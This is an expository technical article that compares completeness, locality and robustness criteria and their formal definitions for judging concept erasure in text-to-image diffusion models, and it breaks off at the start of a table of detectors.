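# Completeness, Locality and Robustness as Criteria for Judging Concept Erasure in Image Generators

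## What concept erasure is and why it needs three criteria

Concept erasure modifies a text-to-image model, a program that generates pictures from written prompts, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept such as nudity, a living artist's style or a particular person's face. The chosen concept is called the target concept, the model before the change is the base model, and the model after it is the erased model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual aim, which is to keep the target out of the images while preserving the model's general ability to generate.

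Researchers judge the result by three criteria. Completeness is how rarely the target appears in the erased model's images. Locality is how little the erasure changes images of other concepts. Robustness is whether the suppression holds when someone rewords the request, makes it indirectly, or searches for an input that brings the target back.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Much of this research concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are public. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes it as three components. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder, typically the one from the image-and-text model CLIP, turns the prompt into an embedding, which is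 a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A network called a U-Net removes noise from latents.

During training, developers add random noise to the latents of real images and train the U-Net to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise in it, the program removes some of that noise, and these two steps repeat until a clean latent remains, which the decoder expands into an image.

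The prompt steers this process through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the half-formed image supplies a query vector. Two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each token's vector into a key and a value. The layer compares every query in $Q$ with every key in $K$ and uses the strength of the matches to mix the values in $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

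Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the softmax function converts the matches into weights that sum to one. Classifier-free guidance further strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program amplifies the difference.

The text encoder mixes information among the tokens before the U-Net receives them, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. Blocking a word's own vector is therefore not enough to stop the model from drawing what the word describes. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of the word "puppy" with the embedding of the marker that closes the prompt, and the model could still draw a puppy.

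### What counts as a concept, and why developers erase it

*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a distinct semantic factor that influences the image, such as an object, a style or an attribute. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) includes concepts as varied as the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style, "freedom" and "violence". Some of these have much less clear boundaries than others. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports a small study in which 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated, from one to five, how confident they were that a further image was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and works by a similar human artist 3.16. If viewers are this unsure about genuine works, a finding that a style has been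 erased will always be less certain than a finding that an object, such as a garbage truck, has been erased.

Erasure also differs from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy. Erasing nudity does not require a list of the images the model learned it from, which developers usually cannot produce.

The obvious alternative to erasure is a filter that inspects each finished image. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with one, but its developers had also released the code and weights, so users could switch the filter off. Retraining on cleaned data is harder to undo, but it takes a lot of computation and worked poorly for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts known for producing inappropriate pictures, a nudity detector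 found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4, 417 from version 2.0, and 134 from version 1.4 after they applied their own erasure method. Filters remain reasonable where a company keeps its model on its own servers, but if the weights are public, the weights themselves have to be changed.

### Three families of method

Fine-tuning continues the training of the base model, or of small parts added to it, towards a new objective. The method of Gandikota and colleagues, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), trains the network to match this prediction:

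$$n_{\text{erased}} = n_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(n_{\text{with}} - n_{\text{without}})$$

Here $n_{\text{with}}$ and $n_{\text{without}}$ are the noise that the base model predicts in a partly denoised image with and without the target's name as the prompt, and $n_{\text{erased}}$ is what the model being trained learns to predict when given that name. The bracketed term is what the name adds to the prediction, and subtracting it, scaled by $\eta$, pushes the erased model in the opposite direction. Receler (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the base weights unchanged and inserts a small "eraser" after each cross-attention layer, trained against prompts optimised to revive the target. MACE first edits the attention matrices so that neighbouring words stop carrying traces of the target, then trains a small add-on for each of up to 100 concepts. According to *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and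 Pham, 2025), STEREO repeatedly searches the erased model for new token vectors that bring the target back, then erases them all from the original model at once.

Closed-form editing skips training and solves for new attention matrices directly. UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

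$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

where $E$ is a list of embeddings to erase, $v_i^*$ is the output the old matrix gives for a harmless substitute (such as "art" in place of an artist's name), and $P$ is a list of embeddings to preserve. The solution takes less than a minute to compute. RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, repeats edits of this kind. After each one it derives the embeddings that would still regenerate the target and redirects those too, all within about three seconds. The border with fine-tuning is not sharp: Kim and Qi file MACE under closed-form editing, while *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) treats it as a hybrid.

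Methods that intervene during generation leave the weights unchanged. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) alters the guidance step to steer away from unsafe content. SAFREE detects undesirable content in the prompt's embedding and suppresses it by projection. Before denoising begins, Semantic Surgery estimates how strongly the target is present in the prompt and subtracts a proportionally scaled vector for it. These methods adapt to each prompt and need no retraining, but, as with a filter, anyone who holds the weights can leave out the extra step.

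### Why neither completeness nor locality is enough alone

A model that returns a plain grey image for every prompt has perfect completeness, because the target concept never appears, but it is useless. The unmodified base model has perfect locality, because every other concept survives exactly as before, but it still generates the target. Each model would rank first on a test that measured only the criterion it meets perfectly.

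Real erasure methods can substantially damage images unrelated to the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase increasing numbers of artists, then tested the edited model on ordinary image captions. They measured FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images (lower means more alike), and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its text. With 100 artists erased, FID was 15.09, close to the base model's 14.49. With 500 erased, FID was 72.40 and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.32 to 21.06. An evaluator who checked only for the erased styles could have missed this damage.

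ESD shows the same tension at the scale of single objects. Its developers erased ten object classes one at a time. On average, an image classifier recognised the erased class in 78.2 per cent of images before erasure and 12.6 per cent after. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. "French horn" was the most thoroughly erased class, falling from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent, and would be the best result in the table if completeness were the only criterion. But erasing it also did the most harm to the other classes, whose recognition fell from 75.8 to 49.4 per cent. Erasing "church" did the least harm to the others, but recognition of "church" itself fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent.

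The strength setting $\eta$ controls a trade-off between removing a concept and preserving others. For nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83 per cent of cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects by 7 per cent, while $\eta=10$ removed 92 per cent and reduced accuracy by 34 per cent. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the right setting depends on the application, which seems correct. Because of this trade-off, a paper that reports only one of the two effects gives readers very little information.

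### Why passing both tests is still not enough

Suppose an evaluator erases "car", requests "a photo of a car" a few hundred times, and gets no cars, while aeroplanes and dogs look as they did before. The model passes both tests, but a user who types "jeep" still gets one. Huang and colleagues use this example to criticise methods that change only how cross-attention processes the text, because these methods break the link between particular words and the image but have no mechanism for identifying a jeep as a kind of car. The UCE objective, for example, has one sum over the embeddings on the erase list and another over those on the preserve list, so any change to a phrase on neither list is a side effect.

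An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests why erasing a concept also blocks some rewordings of it but not others. They used textual inversion, which learns a new token vector for a concept from images, to produce many different tokens for the same concept. When they erased one of these tokens, the others stopped working too; their cosine similarity to it (1 means the same direction) ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. They then ran textual inversion again on the erased model and recovered the concept through a token whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They hypothesize that a concept occupies a whole subspace of the embedding space, so that erasing one direction removes only what lies near it. In a follow-up with STEREO's erasure procedure, erasing two such tokens left an attack success rate (the share of adversarial attempts after which the target reappears) of 85.32 per cent,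 while erasing three lowered it to 3.21 per cent. The experiment covered a handful of concepts on one version of Stable Diffusion, so the threshold of three may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that an erasure can block many tokens for a concept and still leave others that produce it.

In practice, it helps to score robustness separately from completeness, even though it could be seen as completeness on a longer list of prompts. Kim and Qi measure it more or less that way, by putting adversarial prompts into the same formula. But a tester can work through the prompts that name a target, while the ways of asking for it without the name are endless. A robustness result therefore depends on how hard the tester looked, and a combined score would hide this.

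### How the criteria emerged

In March 2023 the ESD paper discussed the efficacy of erasure and its "interference" with other concepts. It did not test robustness separately, and its abstract claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. But by the time Receler appeared in November 2023, other groups had built attacks that recovered supposedly erased concepts. In response, Huang and colleagues' Receler paper named "robustness" and "locality" as the properties a reliable method needs, borrowing the pair from work on language models. It scored robustness separately from efficacy on simple prompts. In March 2024 MACE used efficacy, generality and specificity as its criteria.

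In 2025, Xiong and colleagues gave the three-part definition its present form, with a safety threshold for completeness, a tolerance for locality, and a mathematical stability condition for robustness. Tests have continued to expand since then. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) adds learned embeddings and latents recovered from existing images to the usual text prompts, and Li and colleagues attack through the noise from which generation starts.

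Papers do not yet agree on the vocabulary. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) names two axes and reports attacks alongside them, while *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) combines erasure and preservation in one score and treats robustness separately.

| Source | Completeness | Locality | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues (ESD) | efficacy | low interference, specificity | no separate criterion |
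| Huang and colleagues | efficacy | locality | robustness |
| Lu and colleagues | efficacy | specificity | generality |
| Kim and Qi | erasure effectiveness | model fidelity | robustness |
| Nguyen and colleagues | completeness | effectiveness | robustness |
| Xiong and colleagues | completeness | locality (fidelity) | robustness |
| *To Erase, or Not to Erase* | erasure effectiveness | model utility preservation | robustness, outside the two axes |

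The names in a column are not exact synonyms. Generality in MACE covers synonyms of the target phrase but not an adversary's optimised prompts. Its specificity covers only unrelated concepts, whereas locality for Xiong and colleagues covers every concept except the target, including close neighbours. The most confusing name is "effectiveness", which Kim and Qi use to mean that the target has gone and Nguyen and colleagues use to mean that image quality has survived. Kim and Qi also define an "erasure success rate" that counts the images in which a classifier still finds the target, so a lower rate means a more successful erasure.

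## The formal definitions and their gaps

Xiong and colleagues wrote the three criteria as conditions on their method, Semantic Surgery, which changes a prompt's embedding before image generation starts. The text encoder $\phi$ turns a prompt $p$ into an embedding $e=\phi(p)$. An operator $T$ maps this embedding to a new one, $e'=T(e)$, which the generator receives in place of $e$. The generator then samples an image $I$ from $p_\theta(I\mid e')$, since different starting noise leads to different images. $\text{Concepts}(I)$ is the set of concepts present in that image, and $C_{\text{erase}}$ is the set of target concepts. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so its expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability that the statement is true.

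Completeness puts a ceiling, the safety threshold, on the presence of the targets:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I\sim p_\theta(I\mid e')}\left[\mathbb{1}(C_{\text{erase}}\subseteq \text{Concepts}(I))\right]\le \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$$

Locality limits how far the presence of any other concept may move. For every $c\notin C_{\text{erase}}$,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{I\sim p_\theta(I\mid e')}[\mathbb{1}(c\in \text{Concepts}(I))]-\mathbb{E}_{I\sim p_\theta(I\mid e)}[\mathbb{1}(c\in \text{Concepts}(I))]\,\right|\le \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

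The two terms are the probability that $c$ appears with and without the operator, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. Robustness is a condition on the operator alone. There must be a constant $L>0$ such that, for any embedding $e$ and any sufficiently small change $\delta$,

$$\lVert T(e+\delta)-T(e)\rVert\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The double bars denote length. Such an operator is locally Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the input changes the output by at most $L$ times as much. With $L=3$, moving the embedding by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3.

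The definitions of completeness and locality apply to one embedding at a time, and Xiong and colleagues do not specify which prompts have to satisfy them. An erased model might pass on "a photo of a cat" and fail on "my cat asleep in the sun", so any verdict depends on which prompts are tested. Both conditions also require a way to decide which concepts an image contains. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) call this an oracle in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* and allow any reasonable detector to serve as one, so the accuracy of the probabilities depends on the detector.

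### Completeness with several targets

The symbol $\subseteq$ means "is a subset of". This works for a single target, because the set containing only "cat" is a subset of $\text{Concepts}(I)$ exactly when the image shows a cat. With two targets, however, an image counts as a failure only if it shows both. For example, a developer might erase cats and dogs, then generate 100 images, of which 30 show only a cat, 30 show only a dog and 40 show neither. The formula would give a failure probability of zero, which is perfect completeness, even though 60 images show an animal the developer wanted to erase.

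Adding targets makes this worse because a longer list can only lower the result. In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues erase 100 celebrities together. Hardly any picture shows all 100, so the unmodified model already satisfies the condition.

The repair is to count an image if it shows any target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I\sim p_\theta(I\mid e')}\left[\mathbb{1}(C_{\text{erase}}\cap \text{Concepts}(I)\neq\varnothing)\right]\le \varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$$

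Here $\cap$ gives the concepts that the two sets share, and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. The invented example now gives 0.60. Xiong and colleagues very probably meant this version, because they use it elsewhere in the paper. Their formula for the risk that an erased concept resurfaces takes the maximum of the indicators over the targets, which is 1 if any target appears.

A separate limit on each target would be weaker. Suppose that each of 100 celebrities appears in 1 per cent of images and no two appear together. Each celebrity meets a limit of 2 per cent, yet every image shows one of them. An average over targets is even weaker. Li and colleagues define their erasure rate as one minus the average presence of the targets, each tested with its own prompt, so 99 fully erased targets and one untouched target give a rate of 99 per cent.

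### Locality and concepts that include the target

Locality protects every concept that is not on the target list, and this includes subtypes of the target. Suppose a developer erases "cat", and the base model, given "a Siamese cat", draws one in 95 per cent of images (another invented figure). "Siamese cat" is not on the list, so its presence may change by no more than the tolerance. But every picture of a Siamese cat is a picture of a cat. If completeness holds for this prompt with $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}=0.05$, Siamese cats can appear in at most 5 per cent of images, which is a fall of at least 90 points where a tolerance of 0.05 allows five. In general, if a subtype appears with probability $b$ before erasure, the two conditions can both hold only when

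$$\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}\ge b$$

A better erasure method cannot get round this, because the contradiction lies in the definitions.

Broader concepts cause a related difficulty. Removing the cat from "a photo of a cat" also removes the only animal in the picture, and "animal" is not a target either. The erased model could keep an animal by drawing a dog, but then dogs would go from appearing in almost no images to appearing in almost all of them, and the locality condition counts a rise as much as a fall because it takes an absolute value. After Xiong and colleagues erased "dog" and "cat", the prompt "dog and cat playing together" produced children playing together. They present this as a success, and many users would agree, but "children" was not a target, and its presence presumably rose far beyond any small tolerance.

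One fix is to protect only concepts that can appear without a target. This removes "Siamese cat" from the protected list, but other cases are less clear. Wang and colleagues chose neighbour concepts by comparing activations (the numbers a network computes internally) for different prompts. For "cat" they got kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. A kitten is a cat, but a tiger is one only in the zoological sense. For "dog" they got puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. An evaluator who counts the loss of labradors as collateral damage therefore penalises a method for successfully erasing "dog".

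Wang and colleagues avoid the formal contradiction by using a detector that gives each image exactly one label from a vocabulary of 65 concepts, so an image labelled "labrador" does not count as "dog". Completeness and locality are then compatible, but a model can pass the test for erasing "dog" while still drawing labradors. That may be acceptable for a benchmark about animals, but it would not be for nudity, where a developer wants every subtype gone.

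Another fix is to keep the list of concepts but apply locality only to prompts that do not request a target. This resolves both the Siamese cat and the children cases, but locality then no longer covers the sofa in "a cat on a sofa". To cover it, an evaluator can compare the erased model's images for that prompt with the base model's images for the same prompt without the cat.

Even after these repairs, nobody can test "every other concept", so Li and colleagues substitute two finite lists, one of related and one of unrelated concepts, and limit the average difference on each. The average can stay small even when one concept is lost. In a list of 50, if one concept vanishes and the others do not change, the average difference is 2 per cent. An absolute tolerance can also miss a complete loss. If umbrellas appear in 4 per cent of the images for "a rainy street", removing them all is a change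 of only 4 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of 5.

### Why smoothness does not amount to robustness

The robustness condition does not distinguish a robust erasure from no erasure. The identity map, $T(e)=e$, erases nothing but satisfies the condition with $L=1$, since the output moves exactly as far as the input. A constant map, which replaces every prompt with the same embedding, satisfies it for any $L$ while discarding all the information in the prompt.

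This matters when the definition is applied to fine-tuning methods such as ESD and closed-form edits such as UCE, which usually leave the text embedding alone and change the generator. To test completeness and locality, the evaluator only has to replace $p_\theta(I\mid e')$ with the distribution of images from the edited generator. For robustness, however, $T$ is the identity, so every such method passes with $L=1$, even if a reworded prompt can still produce the erased concept.

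For suppression to survive a change of prompt, two further facts have to hold. Write $g(e)$ for the probability that the generator draws the target when it receives the embedding $e$. First, completeness must hold at the original prompt, so that $g(T(e))\le\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$. Second, the generator must itself be smooth: for some constant $\lambda$, $|g(a)-g(b)|\le\lambda\lVert a-b\rVert$ for any two embeddings $a$ and $b$. Then

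$$g(T(e+\delta))\;\le\; g(T(e))+\lambda\lVert T(e+\delta)-T(e)\rVert\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}+\lambda L\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first step uses the generator's smoothness and the second uses completeness together with the operator's smoothness.

With invented values $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}=0.02$, $\lambda=0.05$ and $L=2$, the product $\lambda L$ is 0.1. If a rewording moves the embedding by 0.5, the target appears with probability at most 0.07, which is a useful guarantee. At a distance of 2 the limit is 0.22, and at 5 it is 0.52. From 9.8 onwards the limit is 1 or more, which gives no information because no probability can exceed 1.

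How quickly this happens in a real model depends on the constants, and Wang and colleagues estimated one of them. Using pairs of prompts for ten concepts, they measured the distance between the two prompts' activations at one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the change in the probability of the original concept. Synonyms lay closest together, followed by changes of scene and swaps to related concepts, then swaps to unrelated concepts. Across hundreds of pairs, the probability never changed by more than about 0.174 per unit of distance. With this constant, the bound becomes useless at a distance of about 5.6 if the erasure does not amplify differences in that space ($L=1$) and $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe 0.174 as a conservative upper limit for that layer and those concepts, so the true probability would often lie well below the bound. The result supports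 the assumption that generation is smooth, but it does not extend the guarantee to distant prompts.

Many of the prompts that matter are distant. "A jockey at the racetrack" shares no important word with "a photo of a horse", yet can produce a horse. Xiong and colleagues test robustness by measuring how often the target appears for paraphrases, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for the target "airplane", rather than by estimating $L$. This is much closer to what a user means by robustness, but it is not the quantity in their definition.

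A small $L$ may not even be desirable. Suppose the embeddings of "cat" and "lynx" are a distance $d$ apart, and erasing "cat" requires an operator to move it by $m$ while leaving "lynx" in place. The two outputs are then at least $m-d$ apart, so $L$ must be at least $m/d-1$. With the invented values $m=6$ and $d=2$, $L$ is at least 2. Locality therefore requires the operator to change more abruptly when the preserved concept is closer to the erased one.

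### What the theorems about Semantic Surgery prove

In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues give a theorem for each criterion, with proofs that concern one specific operator. For a target $c$, the operator uses a direction $\Delta e$, the embedding of the target's name minus the embedding of an empty prompt. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and this direction, then uses an S-shaped function to convert the result into an estimate $\hat\rho$, between 0 and 1, of the target's presence. If $\hat\rho$ reaches an activation threshold $\tau$, set to 0.5 by default, the operator subtracts $\hat\rho\,\Delta e$. Otherwise it leaves the prompt unchanged.

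The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- **Separability.** Prompts that contain the target have clearly higher cosine similarities than prompts that do not, apart from a small share $\delta_{\text{sep}}$ of exceptions. When there is no exception, $\hat\rho$ lies within $\delta_{\text{err}}$ of the true presence, which is 0 or 1.
- **Accurate subtraction.** Subtracting the direction at its true strength gives an embedding within a distance $\xi$ of the embedding for the same prompt without the target.
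- **Smooth generation.** The probability $g_c(e)$ that concept $c$ appears changes by at most $\lambda_c$ per unit of distance.

Xiong and colleagues checked separability with three groups of 100 prompts for each of several concepts. For "chair", the first group named a chair, the second used a variant such as "seat", and the third replaced the chair with something unrelated, such as a lamp. The third group had clearly lower similarities than the other two. However, the check did not include prompts that an attacker had designed to fall on the wrong side of the threshold. They cite the method's high efficacy in their experiments as evidence for accurate subtraction. This makes the argument for completeness partly circular, because they use the erasure's success to support an assumption from which they then derive that success.

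**Theorem 4** concerns completeness. Under the three assumptions, the modified embedding lies within $\xi+\delta_{\text{err}}\lVert\Delta e\rVert$ of the ideal one, the embedding of the prompt without the target. Smoothness then keeps the target's probability within $\lambda_c(\xi+\delta_{\text{err}}\lVert\Delta e\rVert)$ of its value at the ideal embedding. The proof sets that value to zero, on the ground that the ideal embedding does not contain the concept. If the smoothness bound is below $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, the target appears with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ plus a term of order $\delta_{\text{sep}}$.

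The step that sets the value to zero is wrong in general, because a prompt can omit a concept and still produce it. Xiong and colleagues show an example themselves: with "tree" as the target, the prompt "a road" still gave pictures with trees, because the generator associates roads with trees. What the argument supports is

$$g_c(e')\;\le\; g_c(e_{\text{ideal}})+\lambda_c\left(\xi+\delta_{\text{err}}\lVert\Delta e\rVert\right)$$

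again apart from the exceptions. The additional term is the base model's own rate of drawing the target when the prompt does not mention it. For roads and trees that rate may be high, and then the theorem guarantees very little.

The full method has an optional step for such cases. A detector checks the first image and, if it finds the target, triggers a second generation with a revised subtraction. Xiong and colleagues prove that this step can lower the risk, but they assume that the subtraction moves the embedding in a direction that lowers the risk, which is most of the difficulty.

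**Theorem 5**, on locality, bounds the change to any concept $d$ that is not a target. The change is exactly zero with probability at least $1-\delta_{\text{sep}}$, and otherwise at most $\kappa=\lambda_d M$, where $M$ is the length of the direction that the operator subtracts. The change is zero when the operator stays off, because an unchanged embedding produces unchanged images. This is an advantage over methods that edit the weights, which can affect every prompt. But the probability applies only to prompts that contain no target. If the target is "cat" and a user asks for "a cat on a sofa", the operator should switch on, so the theorem guarantees only that the change to the sofa is at most $\kappa$.

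Xiong and colleagues' own assumptions suggest that $\kappa$ can be large, although they call it negligible. Suppose the subtraction lowers the probability of a cat from 0.95 to 0.05. Smoothness allows a change of 0.90 only if $\lambda_c M$ is at least 0.90. If the probability of a sofa is about as sensitive to the embedding as the probability of a cat, $\kappa$ is also at least 0.90, and the sofa has practically no protection. They also argue that the direction for an unrelated concept is nearly perpendicular to the direction for the target, so the subtraction barely affects it. This is plausible for sofas and cats, but it is not part of the theorem, and it is least plausible for neighbour concepts. Xiong and colleagues themselves point out, when explaining how they combine several targets, that "gull" and "sparrow" share the features of a bird.

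**Theorem 6** concerns robustness and is meant to show that the operator is locally Lipschitz. The proof works as long as a small change of prompt does not alter which targets the operator treats as present, but it fails at the activation threshold. Just above $\tau=0.5$ the operator subtracts half of $\Delta e$, and just below it subtracts nothing, so an arbitrarily small change of prompt can move the output by half the length of $\Delta e$, which no finite $L$ allows. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge such jumps in the proof but assume them away "for simplicity". Yet a user would want a guarantee against precisely those paraphrases that push the estimated presence below the threshold. The estimated presence can also change steeply where there are no jumps. Xiong and colleagues set the steepness parameter of the S-shaped function to 0.02, which gives a maximum slope of 12.5, so a change of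 0.01 in cosine similarity can change the estimated presence by up to 0.125.

### Rival definitions

Wang and colleagues leave out smoothness of the operator and put a limit on every prompt. An erased model achieves $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning of a target if, for all prompts $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{the target appears in an image generated from } p)\le\varepsilon$$

This definition takes the worst case over prompts and the average over the random images from each prompt, merging completeness and robustness into a single number. The identity map now fails, as it should, and "a jockey at the racetrack" must meet the same limit as "a photo of a horse". Wang and colleagues use the definition to derive a lower bound on how much robust erasure damages overlapping concepts.

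Testing can refute a claim about all prompts but never confirm it, because there is always another prompt to try. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ from the share of images that show the target across a set of indirect prompts. They call this a worst-case proxy, but an average can be far below the worst case. If one of 20 prompts always produces the target and the other 19 never do, the average is 5 per cent and the maximum is 100 per cent. A tester could check a claim that covered a stated set of prompts instead of all prompts and gave the highest rate within that set.

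To preserve other concepts, Wang and colleagues limit the average change in activations at one layer over prompts for non-target concepts, weighting each concept equally. This limit is less closely tied to what users see than the locality condition is. An edit that acts after that layer can change the images without changing the measured activations, and ruining a single concept changes the average only slightly.

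Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, defines success by what the erased model should draw instead. Let $w$ be the word for the target and $u$ a neutral substitute, such as "object" for "car". For every prompt $p$ that contains $w$, the edited model's distribution of images should match the base model's distribution for $p_u$, the same prompt with $u$ in place of $w$:

$$p_{\theta'}(x\mid p)=p_\theta(x\mid p_u)$$

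Here $\theta'$ stands for the edited weights and $x$ for the image. The requirement applies to each prompt separately, not to an average across prompts. It also specifies what should happen to the rest of the image when a prompt includes the erased concept, which the locality condition handles badly. If the concept is "car", the edited model should draw for "a car on a bridge" whatever the base model draws for "an object on a bridge", so the bridge is protected and replacing the car does not count as damage.

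However, an edited model can match the base model perfectly and still draw the target. Suppose the base model draws a car in 40 per cent of images for "an object on a motorway". A perfectly matched edited model will then draw a car in 40 per cent of images for "a car on a motorway". Whether the erasure is complete can therefore depend on the choice of substitute.

Carter also argues that the two distributions match exactly if the attention matrices give $w$ and $u$ the same key and the same value at every layer. The argument fails in Stable Diffusion because the text encoder mixes information between words, which leaves traces of the car in the encodings of the other words in "a car on a bridge". A second theorem limits the change on unrelated prompts in proportion to the size of the weight change. As Carter states it, its smoothness assumption does not distinguish unrelated prompts from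 others, so the same limit would seem to apply to prompts that name the target, where erasure is meant to cause a large change.

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, define erasure through information. Their method, SCORE, uses a variable $C$ that equals 1 if the prompt contains the target and 0 if it does not, and writes $X$ for the image. The goal is

$$P_{\theta'}(X\mid C=1)=P_{\theta'}(X\mid C=0)$$

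When this holds, the mutual information between $C$ and $X$ is zero, so the image provides no information about whether the prompt contained the target. Each side of the equation is an average over a mix of prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are included and how often each occurs.

Zero mutual information is neither sufficient nor necessary for completeness. A model that draws a car for every prompt satisfies the equation, because its images reveal nothing about the prompt. A model that removes every car but keeps every road can violate it. If prompts that mention cars also mention roads more often than other prompts do, a road in the image makes it more likely that the prompt mentioned a car. An evaluator would have to balance the prompts that mention cars against those that don't in every other respect before the equation measured the erasure.

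Fu and colleagues also claim that if the mutual information is zero, it stays zero under any distribution of adversarial prompts, but an invented example shows otherwise. Suppose "a car" always produces a car, "a red car" always produces a tree, and prompts without cars produce each half of the time. If the two car prompts are equally common, both sides of the equation are half cars and half trees, so the mutual information is zero. Yet an attacker who sends only "a car" gets a car every time. Independence would hold for every choice of prompts only if each prompt with the target gave the same distribution of images as each prompt without it. All prompts would then give the same distribution, so the model's output would not depend on the prompt.

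Li and colleagues stay closest to laboratory practice. They seek the erased model with the highest erasure rate, subject to limits on the average change in retained concepts and on the success of attacks. To measure attack success, they average the results of each attack method on a list over the targets, then take the worst average. Testers can check whether a model meets this limit, but the guarantee covers only the listed attacks.

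| Definition | Condition on the target | Worst case over | Average over | Condition on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | presence at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ | no stated set of prompts | images from one prompt | each changes by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | presence at most $\varepsilon$ | all prompts | images from each prompt | average change in activations below a limit |
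| Carter | images match those for a substitute prompt | all prompts containing the target word | nothing: whole distributions must match | images stay close for every prompt without the word or its synonyms |
| Fu and colleagues | images independent of whether the prompt has the target | nothing | all prompts in each group | separate measure of fidelity |
| Li and colleagues | highest erasure rate, with a limit on attack success | listed attack methods | targets | average difference below a limit |

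These definitions can require opposite results from the same prompt. "A jockey at the racetrack" contains neither "horse" nor a synonym for it, so it is an unrelated prompt under Carter's definition, and the erased model should still produce much the same pictures as before, including horses. Under the definition of Wang and colleagues, the pictures must not contain horses. A developer who erases "horse" must decide whether that prompt counts as a request for a horse before anyone can judge whether the erasure succeeded.

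## Measuring completeness: prompts, detectors and sample size

Once a developer has decided which prompts count as requests for the target, an evaluator can measure completeness in five steps: choose prompts, generate images with the erased model, run a detector on each image, count the images in which it finds the target, and compare their share with the safety threshold. A different choice at any step can change the same model's result from a pass to a failure.

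### Choosing prompts and generating images

The usual test for an erased object uses direct prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Wang and colleagues generated 100 images from direct prompts for each pair of method and target. They gave the base and erased models the same starting noise so that differences between the images came from the erasure, not chance.

Nudity is harder to test because many prompts produce it without naming it. The standard collection is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which contains 4,703 prompts found by searching Lexica, a website of generated images, for 26 keywords and phrases. For *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked three experts to label each image. Nudity appeared in only 15.52 per cent of the images.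 An erased model that shows nudity in 1 per cent of I2P images therefore still shows it about one-sixteenth as often as the original model, which is a weaker result than 1 per cent on prompts that always produced nudity before erasure.

Offensive wording is a poor predictor of whether a prompt will produce the target. Chen and colleagues also tested 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, all rated highly toxic by an automatic scorer. Only 23.13 per cent of the resulting images showed nudity, violence or horror. The figure was 75.83 per cent for a set of 30 template prompts, although the scorer rated only about a tenth of them highly toxic. It is better to choose test prompts by the images the base model generates from them.

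The evaluator must also decide how many images to make from each prompt. One image per prompt is enough to estimate the average rate over a large set of prompts, but it gives almost no information about any single prompt. For a human check of nudity erasure, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used 100 prompts with 20 seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the starting noise). Using several seeds can reveal a prompt that gives a clean picture from one seed and a nude from another.

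### What each detector decides

Different targets need different detectors, and each has its own rule for what counts as a detection.

| Detector | Usual target | What counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|
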